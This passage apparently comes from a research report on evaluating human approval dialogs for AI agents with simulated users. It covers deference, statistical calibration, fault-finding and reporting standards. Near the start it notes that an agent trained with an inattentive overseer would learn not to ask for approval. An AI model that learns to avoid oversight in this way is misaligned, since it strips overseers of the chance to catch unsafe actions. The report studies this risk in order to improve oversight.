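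In the last row, the agent does better overall by not asking. An agent trained with an overseer this inattentive would tend to learn not to ask, and a simulation with only a vigilant overseer would not reveal this. The calculation doesn't account for checks that end the task early, but this makes little difference in the last row.

Overman and Bayati took a step in this direction in a simpler maze experiment. They set the overseer's penalty for checking at ten times the agent's penalty for asking. The overseer then checked at about 32% of steps while the agent asked at about 40%, and the pair still avoided every hazard. However, they assumed that the overseer could recognise danger.

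### Do models defer to an agent as people do?

Automation bias is a problem only when the machine is wrong, so a test of deference has to include bad advice as well as good. Recchia and colleagues found that people moved towards a model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. A realistic simulated user would have to be misled to a similar degree.

Neither τ-bench study directly measured how readily simulated users accept an agent's account. The simulators were polite and tended to change approach instead of complaining, which suggests they would accept it too readily. But Anthropic's automated check, whose role was to look for danger, blocked most of the dangerous commands that human testers let through. How much a model defers may therefore depend heavily on its role.

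*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* found that changing only the task also substantially altered whether phone agents allowed the same permission pop-up. The size of the effect varied between models and types of permission. These models were trying to complete tasks, not imitate users, but a user simulator with a goal could be influenced in the same way. People also approve requests to get on with their work, so simulators and people might reach similar approval rates for partly similar reasons. Even then, they might respond differently to a change in the dialog.

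The invoice team could measure deference by writing a summary that wrongly describes report.csv as containing only totals, then comparing the share of reviewers who approve the email with that summary to the share who approve it with no summary. Suppose 75% of people approve the email with the false summary and 55% approve it without one, while 5% of simulated reviewers approve it in either case. The simulation would make the false summary look harmless, even though it raised unsafe approvals among people by 20 percentage points. The team should run the same comparison with a correct summary, since a reviewer who ignores all advice would also fail to benefit from good advice.

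### One model in several roles

A team may use one family of models to run the agent, write the explanation in the dialog and play the user. Their mistakes may then coincide. Suppose the summary leaves out the source of report.csv in 10% of cases, and the simulated reviewer overlooks the source in the log in 10% of cases. If a is the first probability, m the second and ρ the correlation between the two errors, both happen together with probability

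a × m + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × m(1 − m)).

This is 1% if the errors are independent and 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5. If the team knows which requests are unsafe, it will at least see these approvals. If it relies on simulated reviewers to point out what the summary lacks, it may not learn of the omission, because the model that left out the file's source as unimportant when writing the summary may also fail to flag its absence when reviewing. The simulated reviewer may also understand phrasing typical of its own model family more easily than people would.

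*The Oversight Game* used Qwen3 as both the agent and the overseer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, turned the original tasks into the step descriptions that both read. The agent and overseer agreed almost perfectly about which steps were risky, perhaps partly because both came from Qwen3, though their shared reward also pushed them towards agreement.

Seshadri and colleagues found a hint that results look more stable when the same model plays both agent and user. When GPT-4o played both, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs, compared with 3.3 points when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the user. They ran each pairing only three times, which is too few to establish the difference. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that using the same model makes results more accurate.

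To look for shared errors, the team could have three model families each play both the agent and the reviewer, then compare the three same-family pairs with the six mixed ones. If reviewers miss more omissions by agents from their own family, the team should not use same-family pairs to evaluate the dialog. Mixed pairs would still have faults common to most models, such as the excessive cooperation that Zhou and colleagues observed in simulators from several companies.

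## Can a small human sample correct a large simulated one?

Statistical calibration uses a small human sample to remove a simulation's error, and it needs human answers only to the dialogs in question. The conditions under which a team could skip calibration show most clearly what it has to fix.

### When simulated answers could replace human ones

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out conditions for using a model's output as research data, and Hullman and colleagues apply them to simulated participants. One condition is that the model was not trained on the studies used to test it. Such training leakage would make the model look more accurate on old studies than it will be on a new approval prompt. To rule it out, a team needs a model with documented training data, or studies that appeared after the model's training ended. The large commercial models,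 which tend to imitate people best, usually come with only a training cut-off date.

The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to the variables in the analysis. In a comparison of two dialogs, the average error must be the same under both. Small errors that differ between the dialogs are enough to create an effect that doesn't exist:

| | Dialog A | Dialog B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
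| People who approve the unsafe request | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Simulation's error | +2 points | −2 points | |
| Simulated participants who approve | 32% | 28% | 4 points |

The errors are small and average to zero, so a check on the overall approval rate would miss them. But with 2,500 simulated participants per dialog, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1.5 to 6.5 points, and the team would report that dialog B is safer. If the team repeated the study many times, only about 13% of its intervals would include the true difference of zero. With ten times as many simulated participants, almost none would.

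*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem in artificial data where the right answer was known. The example was about labels a model gives to documents, such as whether a post contains hate speech. The labels were right 90% of the time. When the researchers used them in a regression as if all were correct, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The intervals allowed for the limited number of documents but not for the errors in the labels.

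A team can confirm that the errors are equal only by testing both dialogs on people, which already gives it a human comparison. Hullman and colleagues argue that, for substitution in general, a researcher who could be sure of the second condition would no longer need the simulation. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that simulated subjects can "amplify – but not fully replace" a small sample of real ones.

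### Correcting an average

The best-known way to combine the two kinds of data is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose 200 people each decide whether to approve one unsafe request. For each of these trials, the team gives the model the same request and a persona built from that person's details, and records what the model does. It then runs 5,000 more simulated trials, using other people's details and requests from the same pool. The calculation uses these quantities:

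- H is the share of people who approved, here 0.40.
- S is the share of simulated participants who approved on the same 200 trials, here 0.20.
- L is the share who approved in the large simulated set, here 0.22.
- λ (lambda) is a weight, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much the simulation counts.

The corrected estimate of the human approval rate is

H + λ(L − S).

At λ = 1, the estimate is 0.40 + (0.22 − 0.20) = 0.42. This equals 0.22 + (0.40 − 0.20), the large simulated average plus the 20 points by which the simulation underestimated the human average on the human trials. At λ = 0, the estimate is just the human average, 0.40.

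The estimate rises by two points because the model approved slightly less often on the human trials than on the large set. This suggests that the 200 trials happened to include more cautious people, or more obvious attacks, than the population, so the human average is probably a little too low.

The corrected estimate centres on the true human rate even if the simulation is badly biased, provided both sets of trials are random draws from the same population. S and L then have the same expected value, so L − S averages zero over many repetitions. For example, a model that denied every request would give S = L = 0 and leave the estimate at 0.40. A poor simulation either makes the estimate less precise or doesn't improve it.

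Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list the conditions for this guarantee. The human trials and the large set must come from the same population, and the team must have the details that the model uses for every trial in both. So the team can't have a language model invent the 5,000 personas, and needs something like a random sample of its own user records instead. The model also must not have learned from the human answers in the study. This is a weaker condition than no training leakage, because a model that has memorised old experiments on warnings still meets it.

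Design-based supervised learning, a related method from Egami and colleagues, also uses a human sample to correct simulated answers. It lets the team make some trials more likely to go to people than others, as long as the team sets each trial's probability in advance and none is zero. For example, the team could give people a random half of the long workflows and a random tenth of the short ones. It would then multiply the simulation's error on each human trial by 2 for long workflows and by 10 for short ones, to account for the trials that people didn't see. When the human trials are a simple random sample and the team is estimating an average, the method is the same as prediction-powered inference with λ = 1.

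In plug-in correction, which Ludwig and colleagues describe, the team uses the human trials to model how the simulation's error varies with features of the trial. If the simulated reviewers' approval rate is 10 percentage points too low for short workflows and 30 points too low for long ones, the team adds 10 points to the first rate and 30 to the second. The correction relies on an accurate model of the error.

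### How much precision the simulation adds

Calibration is only worth the trouble if the combined estimate is more precise than the human average alone. Let y be a person's decision and f the simulated decision on the same trial, each 1 for approval and 0 for denial. Let n be the number of human trials and N the number in the large set. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the variance of the estimate as

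Var(y − λf) / n + λ² Var(f) / N.

Now write σ_y and σ_f for the standard deviations of the human and simulated decisions, and ρ (rho) for the correlation between them. Expanding the first term gives

[σ_y² − 2λρσ_yσ_f + λ²σ_f²(1 + n/N)] / n.

This is smallest when λ = ρσ_y / [σ_f(1 + n/N)], the value that Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, also give. Putting it back into the formula leaves

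(σ_y² / n) × [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)].

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance from people alone, and the bracket is the fraction of that variance left after adding the simulation. Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size, which is the number of people needed to get the same precision without the simulation.

In the example, suppose the model predicted approval for 28 of the 80 people who approved and 12 of the 120 who denied. It is then 3.5 times as likely to predict approval for someone who approved as for someone who denied, but the correlation between its answers and theirs is only 0.31. The best λ is 0.36, which gives an estimate of 0.407 that is about as precise as one from 220 people without the model. The margin of error falls from 6.8 to 6.5 percentage points either way.

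Setting λ = 1 would have widened the margin of error to 7.4 points, as if the team had tested only 168 people, because the full correction adds more noise from the simulation than it removes. In this example, λ = 1 improves on the human average only if the correlation is above about 0.42.

The table shows the effective sample size at the best λ with 200 people and 5,000 further simulated trials.

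| Correlation between simulated and human decisions | Variance compared with people alone | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 202 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 219 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 263 |
| 0.7 | 53% | 378 |
| 0.9 | 22% | 904 |

The gain in precision depends on the square of the correlation between simulated and human results, so weakly correlated simulations add almost nothing. To get the precision of 200 people from 100, the team needs a correlation of about 0.71. Running more simulations hardly helps. With 200 people and a correlation of 0.3, going from 5,000 simulated trials to an unlimited number raises the effective sample size from 219 to 220.

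Approving too rarely also limits how strongly a simulation's decisions can correlate with people's. If people approve 40% of the time and the model 20%, the model has to disagree with at least half of the people who approve. Even with no other mistakes, the correlation would be 0.61, too low for the team to halve the human sample. The team can avoid this limit by recording the model's probability of approving instead of a single click, since that probability can be too low on average and still rise and fall with people's decisions.

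These figures assume that the team knows the best λ, but it has to estimate λ from the same few people. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for normally distributed data and an unlimited simulated set, tuning λ with n people beats the human average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is 0.07 for 200 people and 0.24 for 20.

Using the same answers to choose λ and to calculate the estimate can also make the intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is to split the human sample in half, choose λ on one half and calculate the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. This raises the threshold for 20 people to 0.35. The method is therefore least dependable with very small human samples, where teams would most like to use it.

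### Comparing two dialogs

To estimate a treatment effect, the team can correct the approval rate for each dialog and subtract one from the other. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows how to do this in randomised experiments without biasing the estimated effect. One of its methods gives each dialog its own λ, which suits prompts A and B because simulated reviewers may predict people's decisions better with a short summary than with a long log that people skim.

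Suppose the figures above are for prompt A, with a λ of 0.36. For prompt B, 30% of people approve. The simulated approval rates are 15% on the same trials and 14% on the large set, and the best λ is 0.20. The corrected rates are 40.7% for A and 29.8% for B, so the estimated effect is 10.9 points, compared with 10 points from the human data alone.

In one variant, the model decides for each persona under both prompts. A persona that approves under one prompt will often approve under the other, so the difference between its two answers varies less than the difference between the answers of two separate personas. This reduces only the noise from the large simulated set, and that noise is already small if the set has thousands of trials.

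The guide to their software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, contains an example in which the standard error falls from 0.133 to about 0.096, roughly what adding 90% more participants would achieve. But the data are made up, and the code builds the predictions directly from the outcomes, with correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77. The guide also says that any positive correlation helps, which is too strong a claim for small samples, given the threshold that Mani and colleagues derived.

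Even with such good predictions, the software recommends spending $4,850 of a $5,000 budget on people. At $5 per person and one cent per prediction, that pays for 970 people, and the remaining $150 pays for two predictions for each of 7,500 personas.

### The gains so far

Results with real participants are much more modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by David Broska and others that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. If the formula for an average roughly holds for the effects in that study, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

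Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers to each of three survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, and simulated the other respondents in four ways. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. After correction with a tuned λ, the average error was 3% to 5%. Most of that improvement came from the human answers, since the tuned λ, which sets the weight given to the simulated answers, averaged between 0.05 and 0.30.

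Tuning λ improved precision for all 12 combinations of question and method, raising effective sample size by 1% to 14%. The largest gain was for calorie intake, with personas based on what each person had eaten on an earlier day. Neither of the two opinion questions gained more than 6%. These gains shrank as the researchers increased the human sample from 50 to 200. With λ fixed at 1, every combination lost precision, by 14% to 73%.

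Human answers can be used to train the model as well as to correct its results. The researchers tested different ways to divide 1,000 human answers between the two uses, and the error was smallest when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction.

Both studies predate the current generation of models, and better predictions would bring larger gains. But people's inconsistency limits those gains, as Jessica Hullman also argues in the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*. Suppose the same person's decisions on two equivalent requests correlate at 0.5, and the remaining variation comes from momentary distraction that nobody could predict. Even a perfect model of that person would then correlate with any one decision at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71, which is just enough to halve the human sample. If people are less consistent than this when they approve requests, no model could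 halve the sample.

Whether a 14% gain is worthwhile depends mostly on what participants cost. In a study with 200 people, it is like recruiting 28 more. At the prices in the software guide, those 28 people would cost $140 and the 5,200 predictions $52, so the team would save $88 but would have to explain a more complicated analysis. If the participants were security specialists at $200 each, the same gain would be worth $5,600. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers ask whether they would be just as happy with the human answers alone once they have enough people to estimate the simulation's error reliably.

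### A worked correction of the approval study

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the summary led to an estimated 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, so a 14% larger effective sample would narrow it from 23.5 points to 23.5 / √1.14 ≈ 22.0 points. If the estimate stayed the same, the interval would still include zero, running from about 19 points fewer to about 3 points more.

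The gain is equivalent to having about 23 people per dialog instead of 20. For the interval to exclude zero with the same estimate, the effective sample would have to be about 2.2 times as large, or roughly 44 people per dialog. Recruiting another 24 people per dialog would be simpler than getting there with simulation, which would require a correlation of about 0.74, around twice what the existing studies suggest.

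This calculation is rough because each person in the experiment made several decisions. When everyone judges the same few requests, the simulation can add precision only by predicting which people are careless. Personas may be bad at this. In *Are You Sure?*, how often people said they checked AI output barely predicted whether they noticed an attack.

Models may be better at predicting which requests will fool people than which users will be fooled. A team that wants to know the average unsafe approval rate across 2,000 requests could test a random 200 of them on people and simulate all 2,000. The simulation would help if it could separate obvious attacks from subtle ones, even if it couldn't predict how individual users differ. The team would have to treat both the requests and the people as random samples when it calculated the confidence interval.

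### When the human sample is the problem

Calibration moves the simulated answers towards those of the people in the study, so if those people differ from the product's users, the corrected estimate will be biased in the same direction. Suppose careless users rarely volunteer for a 20-minute study, so volunteers approve 40% of unsafe requests when all users would approve 55%. The corrected estimate will settle near 40%, with a slightly narrower interval than before. Song and colleagues found in housing data that when the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, every method they tried was biased, including the one that used only the observed outcomes.

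Choosing 5,000 personas that match the real users doesn't solve this. The estimate would then depend on the model to predict how volunteers and users differ, and the study contains no human answers that could correct that prediction. Weighting can help with differences the team has measured, such as age, but not with carelessness if nobody has measured it.

A correction that works for the whole sample can also fail for a group within it. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet survey, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. A team making a claim about older users needs enough older people in its human sample to correct the simulated answers for that group separately.

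The human answers also have to be new to the simulation. If the team adjusts its persona prompt until the simulated answers match those of its 200 participants, the error measured on those 200 will be smaller than the simulation's true error. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it produces intervals that are too narrow. The team can avoid the problem by splitting the human sample, as Cummins recommends for choosing a simulation's settings.

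A team can't calculate a correction for a new dialog without human data on it, and a correction borrowed from an earlier dialog may be wrong. Suppose the simulation approved 20% of unsafe requests under the old dialog and people approved 40%. The team adds the 20-point difference to the simulated rate of 10% for the new dialog and predicts that people will approve 30%. If the simulation's error on the new dialog is actually 32 points, people will approve 42%. The new dialog would look 10 points safer than the old one when it is 2 points worse.

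Hullman and colleagues describe an approach by Manning and Horton that needs human data for only some of the designs. The researcher defines a family of scenarios in advance, then tests a random sample of them on people. For example, a team could combine five wordings, four layouts and three ways of showing the agent's history into 60 dialogs, then test a random 20 on people. It would use the results from 10 of those to choose the simulation's prompt and the other 10 to measure how far off the simulation's predictions are.

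The result is a fair estimate of the typical error across all 60 dialogs, even if the model has memorised some of the material. It doesn't correct the prediction for any particular untested dialog. If predicted differences between two dialogs were typically off by 6 points, a predicted 3-point advantage for one untested dialog would be little reason to choose it over another.

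## Which design decisions can rest on simulated participants, and which need people?

Statistical calibration needs human answers to every dialog it corrects. Some claims about a dialog need fewer people or none, because a team can check them without knowing how closely a simulated participant resembles a user.

### Faults that a team can see for itself

If a simulated reviewer reports that the "View file" link in the invoice dialog opens the wrong file, the team can check by clicking the link, so they don't need to trust the simulation. A false report would take a minute to rule out.

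Much of the evidence on finding faults comes from models that play an expert inspector instead of a user. In a heuristic evaluation, an inspector compares screens with a list of design principles, such as keeping users informed about what the system is doing. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) had GPT-4 inspect screenshots of a rental app and a language-learning app. They also hired ten experienced designers, five for each app.

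| | Rental app | Language app |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems on the combined list | 133 | 113 |
| Found by GPT-4 | 73% | 77% |
| Found by five designers together | 57% | 63% |
| Found by one designer, on average | 18% | 17% |
| False reports from GPT-4 | 43 | 52 |
| False reports from the designers | 6 | 3 |

The combined list contains only problems that GPT-4, the designers or five research assistants reported. It leaves out any they all missed, so all the percentages are probably too high. The researchers also decided themselves which reports were real problems. If they were lenient towards GPT-4's minor complaints, they would have raised its score and lowered the designers'.

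About a third of GPT-4's distinct reports were false, compared with 6% of the designers'. The prompt required at least two problems under each principle, which may have led to some of the false reports. One was that the phone's own Wi-Fi icon could confuse users of the rental app. A team can quickly discard a report like that, so false reports waste time but do little other harm.

GPT-4's advantage disappeared for the 14 most serious problems, of which it found nine and the designers found ten. It also found only six of the 13 problems that involved several screens, while the designers found 11. In the invoice case, such a problem might be a log that calls the attachment "vendor data" and a dialog that calls the same file "report". GPT-4 is now old, and current models may be better at finding problems like this.

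Simulated users can find faults too. SimUser, an earlier tool, has one language model play the user and another play the app. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) notes that 20 rounds of its feedback covered 80% of the usability problems that 48 people had identified. That figure doesn't show how many of the other problems SimUser reported were false alarms. *UXAgent* adds that SimUser has limited value for testing real interfaces, because it simulates the app as well.

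*UXBench* (2026) tests a model's critiques more strictly, by passing each one to the same repair agent and measuring whether the interface improves. A critique that sounds expert but gives the designer nothing useful to change scores poorly.

### Why finding nothing means little

A simulation that finds no faults is much weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. In a walkthrough study by Zhong and colleagues, ten people attempted tasks in two mobile apps while thinking aloud, and GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the same tasks in 16 runs. The people identified ten places where a user might get stuck, while all the model runs together identified three. The models also completed nearly every task, while people completed 88%.

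The set-up may have prevented the model from making some mistakes that people make. With an early version of the prompt, the model wandered through the app and clicked on an advertisement. The researchers then told it to list every plausible next step, rate each one and choose the best. The model also received a full record of the screens it had visited, whereas people took several wrong turns because they misremembered where they had seen a feature. The revised prompt produced sensible walkthroughs, but a team looking for confusing screens needs to see some of the wandering that it reduced.

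Suppose there is an even chance that the invoice dialog contains a serious fault, and that a set of simulated runs would expose such a fault 30% of the time, as in the walkthrough study. If the runs report nothing, the chance that the fault exists is still

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

GPT-4 found 64% of the most serious problems in the heuristic evaluation. If the runs would expose the fault at that rate, the chance that the dialog has it falls to 26%, which is still too high for the team to declare the dialog free of serious faults.

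A team can estimate the simulation's detection rate by planting ten known faults in a copy of the dialog and counting how many the simulation reports. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the estimate may be too high. But if the simulation misses six of the ten, the team knows not to rely on a report that lists no faults.

A team should also ask the model where users might get stuck, even if the model doesn't get stuck itself. In a follow-up, Zhong and colleagues asked the models to rate how confusing each screen was as they worked through the app. When a model flagged a screen, the odds that people had also found it confusing were 2.2 to 7.5 times higher, depending on the run. The ratings were less useful when the models saw single screens without doing the task, and only two of those six runs reliably predicted people's difficulties.

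### Wording that people could misread

The team can check a reported ambiguity by rereading the sentence and deciding whether the wording allows the reported interpretation, though this is harder than checking a broken link. Hazra and colleagues tested whether simulated readers find ambiguities that a direct critique would miss. They gave their 50 personas a survey of 112 questions about AI-generated misinformation, and a second model searched the personas' reasoning for faults in the questions. For comparison, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to criticise the survey directly and paid six people to complete it and comment.

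Four of the researchers rated the criticisms. Their system found 49 important faults that the direct critique missed, and missed 11 that the direct critique found. Both produced better criticisms on average than the paid participants did, some of whom offered none. But the system used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write its criticisms, and gave it a list of common faults in study design. The extra faults may therefore be due as much to the better critic as to the simulated readers.

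Twelve other researchers then tried the system on their own studies. One was surveying women in Ethiopia about digital finance. The simulated respondents exposed a question about borrowing a husband's phone that made no sense for widows and unmarried women. They also showed that women without a phone would still have to say whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The researcher had already found the same kind of problem during fieldwork.

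The twelve researchers rejected many other suggestions. They lowered the system's severity rating for 199 criticisms, raised it for 51, and used 58% of the criticisms they reviewed. A researcher studying people in India thought the personas resembled "a very 1980s archetype", but still found the criticisms useful. Unrealistic personas can still help find ambiguities, as long as someone who knows the users decides which ones matter.

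Simulated participants can also object to wording that people understand. In one of the first-click tests that Kuric and colleagues reran, the simulated participants overwhelmingly complained about a new use of a term and preferred an older word. People noticed the new use, but it didn't seriously confuse them. A team that trusted the simulation would have replaced the term unnecessarily.

Only people can show how common a misreading is. If 10% of users would misread a line in the invoice dialog, a test with five people has a 41% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵). With 22 people the chance is 90%. The team can use simulated misreadings to write the answer options for a comprehension question, then count how many people choose each one.

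### Screening ten dialogs

Inspection is not enough to show that one design beats another, because the team needs to know how behaviour changes. In *AGENT A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 Amazon shoppers to compare two versions of a panel for filtering products. The shorter list of filters led to more purchases, as it had in a large experiment with people. This is encouraging, but a guess between two options would get the direction right half the time.

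Kuric and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's clicks with people's across 45 tasks. The model's most popular place to click matched people's in 71% of tasks, but its overall pattern of clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53%. It usually put nearly all its clicks in one place and missed common human mistakes, such as confusing two similar labels. Neither detailed personas nor a newer model, GPT-5.2, meaningfully improved the results. All three researchers work for a company that sells software for testing with real users, although their data came from studies that various organisations had run for their own purposes.

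Testing many candidate designs with human participants takes a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe approvals from 32% to 24%, a team needs about 490 people per dialog, each making one decision. Testing ten new dialogs against the current one would take about 5,400 people. The team could reduce that number by simulating all ten and testing only the promising ones with people.

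Suppose two of the ten dialogs reduce unsafe approvals and the other eight make no difference. In the replications by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced up to 81% of real main effects and produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the original study had found none. At those rates, the simulation would flag as effective, on average, about 1.6 of the two good dialogs and 6.6 of the eight others.

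| Screening method | Good dialogs flagged | Other dialogs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | – | – | 20% |
| Simulation, highest rates (81% and 83%) | 1.6 | 6.6 | 20% |
| Simulation, most favourable rates (81% and 68%) | 1.6 | 5.4 | 23% |
| Simulation, least favourable rates (73% and 83%) | 1.5 | 6.6 | 18% |
| Highest rates, ignoring dialogs flagged as worse | 1.6 | 3.3 | 33% |
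| Test with people | 1.6 | 0.2 | 89% |

The highest rates are maximums across three models and may not come from the same one, but every combination of rates within the reported ranges gives a result between 18% and 23%. The team therefore learns almost nothing from a flag about whether a dialog works.

The fifth row is fairer to the simulation because it assumes that half of the false effects point in the wrong direction, so the team can drop those dialogs. A third of the remaining flags are right, which is better than chance, but the team still has two useless dialogs for every good one. The last row assumes a human test with the usual 5% false alarm rate, and that half of those false alarms would favour the new dialog.

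Running more simulated participants makes this kind of screening worse, because trivial differences become statistically significant. The team would do better to rank the dialogs by predicted effect and measure how often the simulation predicts a difference between two wordings that people respond to in the same way. Newer models may produce fewer of these false alarms, since GPT-6 Astra exaggerated effects much less in Vivalt's forecasts. Until the team has measured the false alarm rate of its own simulation, it can use the simulation to remove faulty dialogs, then choose a varied set from the rest. The team would learn more from testing one dialog that moves the warning and another that rewrites it than from testing two similar dialogs that the simulation ranked highly.

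### Can a simulation give a safe limit?

A simulation with the wrong approval rate could still be useful if its error always went the same way. If simulated reviewers were always more careless than people, their unsafe approval rate would be an upper limit on the human rate, and a team could accept a dialog when that limit was low enough. If simulated reviewers were always more careful, their rate would be a lower limit, and the team could still reject a dialog when that limit was too high.

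Simulated participants can err in different directions. In the study by Li and colleagues, simulated users often applied security rules too broadly, which would make the simulated approval rate too low. In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, dark patterns misled computer-use agents about twice as often as they misled people. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, simulated customers objected to an agent's mistakes less often than real customers did.

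The direction of the error can change within one study. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. Kuric and colleagues found that simulated participants sometimes overestimated how many people had seen a piece of information. That error would be dangerous in a test of prompt B, which depends on people seeing one sentence.

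Telling the model to be careless doesn't solve the problem, because the team doesn't know whether it is careless enough or careless about the right things. The only guaranteed upper limit comes from assuming that reviewers approve everything, which makes it 100% for every dialog.

Even a true upper limit on how often people approve unsafe requests with each dialog wouldn't show which dialog is safer. Suppose simulated reviewers approve 30% of unsafe requests with dialog A and 20% with dialog B, while people approve 10% and 18%. Both simulated rates are valid upper limits, but dialog B looks safer in the simulation even though people approve more unsafe requests with it.

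A team needs hundreds of human participants to support a claim that the unsafe approval rate is below 1%. If about 300 people each see one unsafe request and nobody approves it, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 1%. Even if the true rate were 0.5%, a test of that size would have only a 22% chance of ending with no approvals. The best dialog in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues still let through 24% of unsafe requests, so few approval prompts are likely to get close to 1%. A product that needs a rate below 1% should block the most dangerous actions automatically.

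### Particular groups and long use

The evaluation of *UXAgent* shows how easily a simulation can suggest a false difference between groups. The system sent 60 personas to a shopping website to buy a jacket, and five user-experience researchers examined the results. Most noticed that non-binary personas bought less often than the others. One suspected a shortage of unisex jackets and found a log in which a non-binary persona searched for one, opened a women's jacket and left without buying. The paper says this log "proved their hypothesis."

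One log can't prove that. With only 20 personas of each gender, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points between two groups. The evaluation also didn't compare the personas with real shoppers, so even a reliable difference might only reflect how the model portrays non-binary people. The researcher who suspected the shortage also started comparing purchases by persona name, though the software had generated the names at random. The log does give the team a reason to check whether the shop stocks unisex jackets and whether shoppers can find them.

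To claim that prompt B suits older users, a team has to test it with older users. Showing that it helps them more than younger users takes far more people than an ordinary comparison. Each age group contains half the sample, which doubles the variance of the estimated effect within each group, and subtracting one group's effect from the other's doubles it again. If 490 people per dialog are enough to detect an effect of 8 points, detecting an 8-point difference between the groups' effects takes about 1,960 per dialog. A team that can't recruit that many could test prompt B with older users alone and limit its claim to them.

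In the heuristic evaluation, the designers found fewer problems as they moved from one task to the next, while GPT-4 performed about equally well throughout. This consistency makes GPT-4 useful for inspecting an interface but a poor substitute for a person answering a fiftieth approval prompt. To learn whether the dialog still works after that many prompts, the team has to follow the same users for weeks or months after release.

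### From first draft to release

The first and least expensive step is for someone on the team to click every link, compare each button's label with what the button does, and check that the dialog describes the same file and recipient that the software will use. Ordinary automated tests can confirm that Deny stops the email. These checks don't need simulated users because the code already determines the results.

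Next, the team can run simulated reviewers to look for faults and misreadings. It should use several kinds of persona, ask where users might go wrong, and include a version of the interface with planted faults. The team can also use simulation to rehearse the human study. One researcher who tried *UXAgent* realised that the planned study counted users' actions without recording their type. Finding this before recruiting anyone saves money, even if the simulated users behave nothing like real ones.

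The team then finalizes the two designs, the requests, the number of participants and the analysis. It also writes down what would count as success, for example that prompt B reduces unsafe approvals without lowering legitimate approvals by more than 3 points. It records the simulation's prediction in the same document, along with the model and settings that produced it. If the team waits to record a prediction until the human results arrive, it can almost always find a simulation that agrees with them.

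The test with people should include legitimate requests, obvious attacks, attacks that span several steps, and at least one incorrect summary. If people do no better with prompt B, the team shouldn't release it based on the simulation. Whatever the result, the team can add the written prediction to the record it needs to judge whether its simulation can predict differences between dialogs.

After release, the team should track individual users over time, because people who keep using an agent may differ from those who stop. Approval rates and decision times can reveal changes in behaviour, but not whether users still catch attacks. To measure that, the team could occasionally insert a staged unsafe request that the software won't carry out. If users refuse 60% of these requests in the first week but only 30% in the tenth, the original test results no longer describe how the dialog performs.

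### What to report about a simulation

A reader can't assess a simulated result without knowing how the team produced it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) brings together recommendations from 22 researchers. It cites a review that found 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five runs fully reproduced the original results. It also cites evidence that changing only a prompt's format can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

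Under the guidelines, researchers should state what the model did in the study, its exact version and settings, and the full design of the system and prompts. They should also share records of the sessions, include an openly available model for comparison, check the output against human judgment, and explain the study's limits. The date of each run also matters, because companies can change a commercial model without renaming it.

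The report on the invoice study should state how much reasoning the team allowed the model and whether the model saw a screenshot, page code or a written description. It should also mention any help the model got that people wouldn't. For example, Kuric and colleagues gave their models a list of clickable places because the models couldn't locate them accurately in an image. A similar list in the invoice study might draw the model's attention to a button or checkbox that a user would overlook.

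The team should report the full prompt, including any instruction to be careful, hurried or suspicious. If the team revised the prompt, it should explain what was wrong with the earlier versions, because a revision that stops simulated users from getting lost may also hide a fault in the interface. The team should report every configuration it tried, how many runs failed or ended in a refusal, and how it counted those runs.

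Readers need to know where each detail in a persona came from. A job title might be taken from a customer record, drawn at random or invented by the model, and only the customer record is evidence about the product's users. The report should include several complete personas and state whether the model that wrote them had seen the dialog.

The results should report simulated and human participants separately. The team could write that it corrected three ambiguous phrases found with simulated reviewers, and that 980 people took part in the comparison of prompts A and B. A headline such as "tested with 5,980 participants" would hide that 5,000 of them were runs of a language model.

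## Does it matter, ethically or legally, that no person took part?

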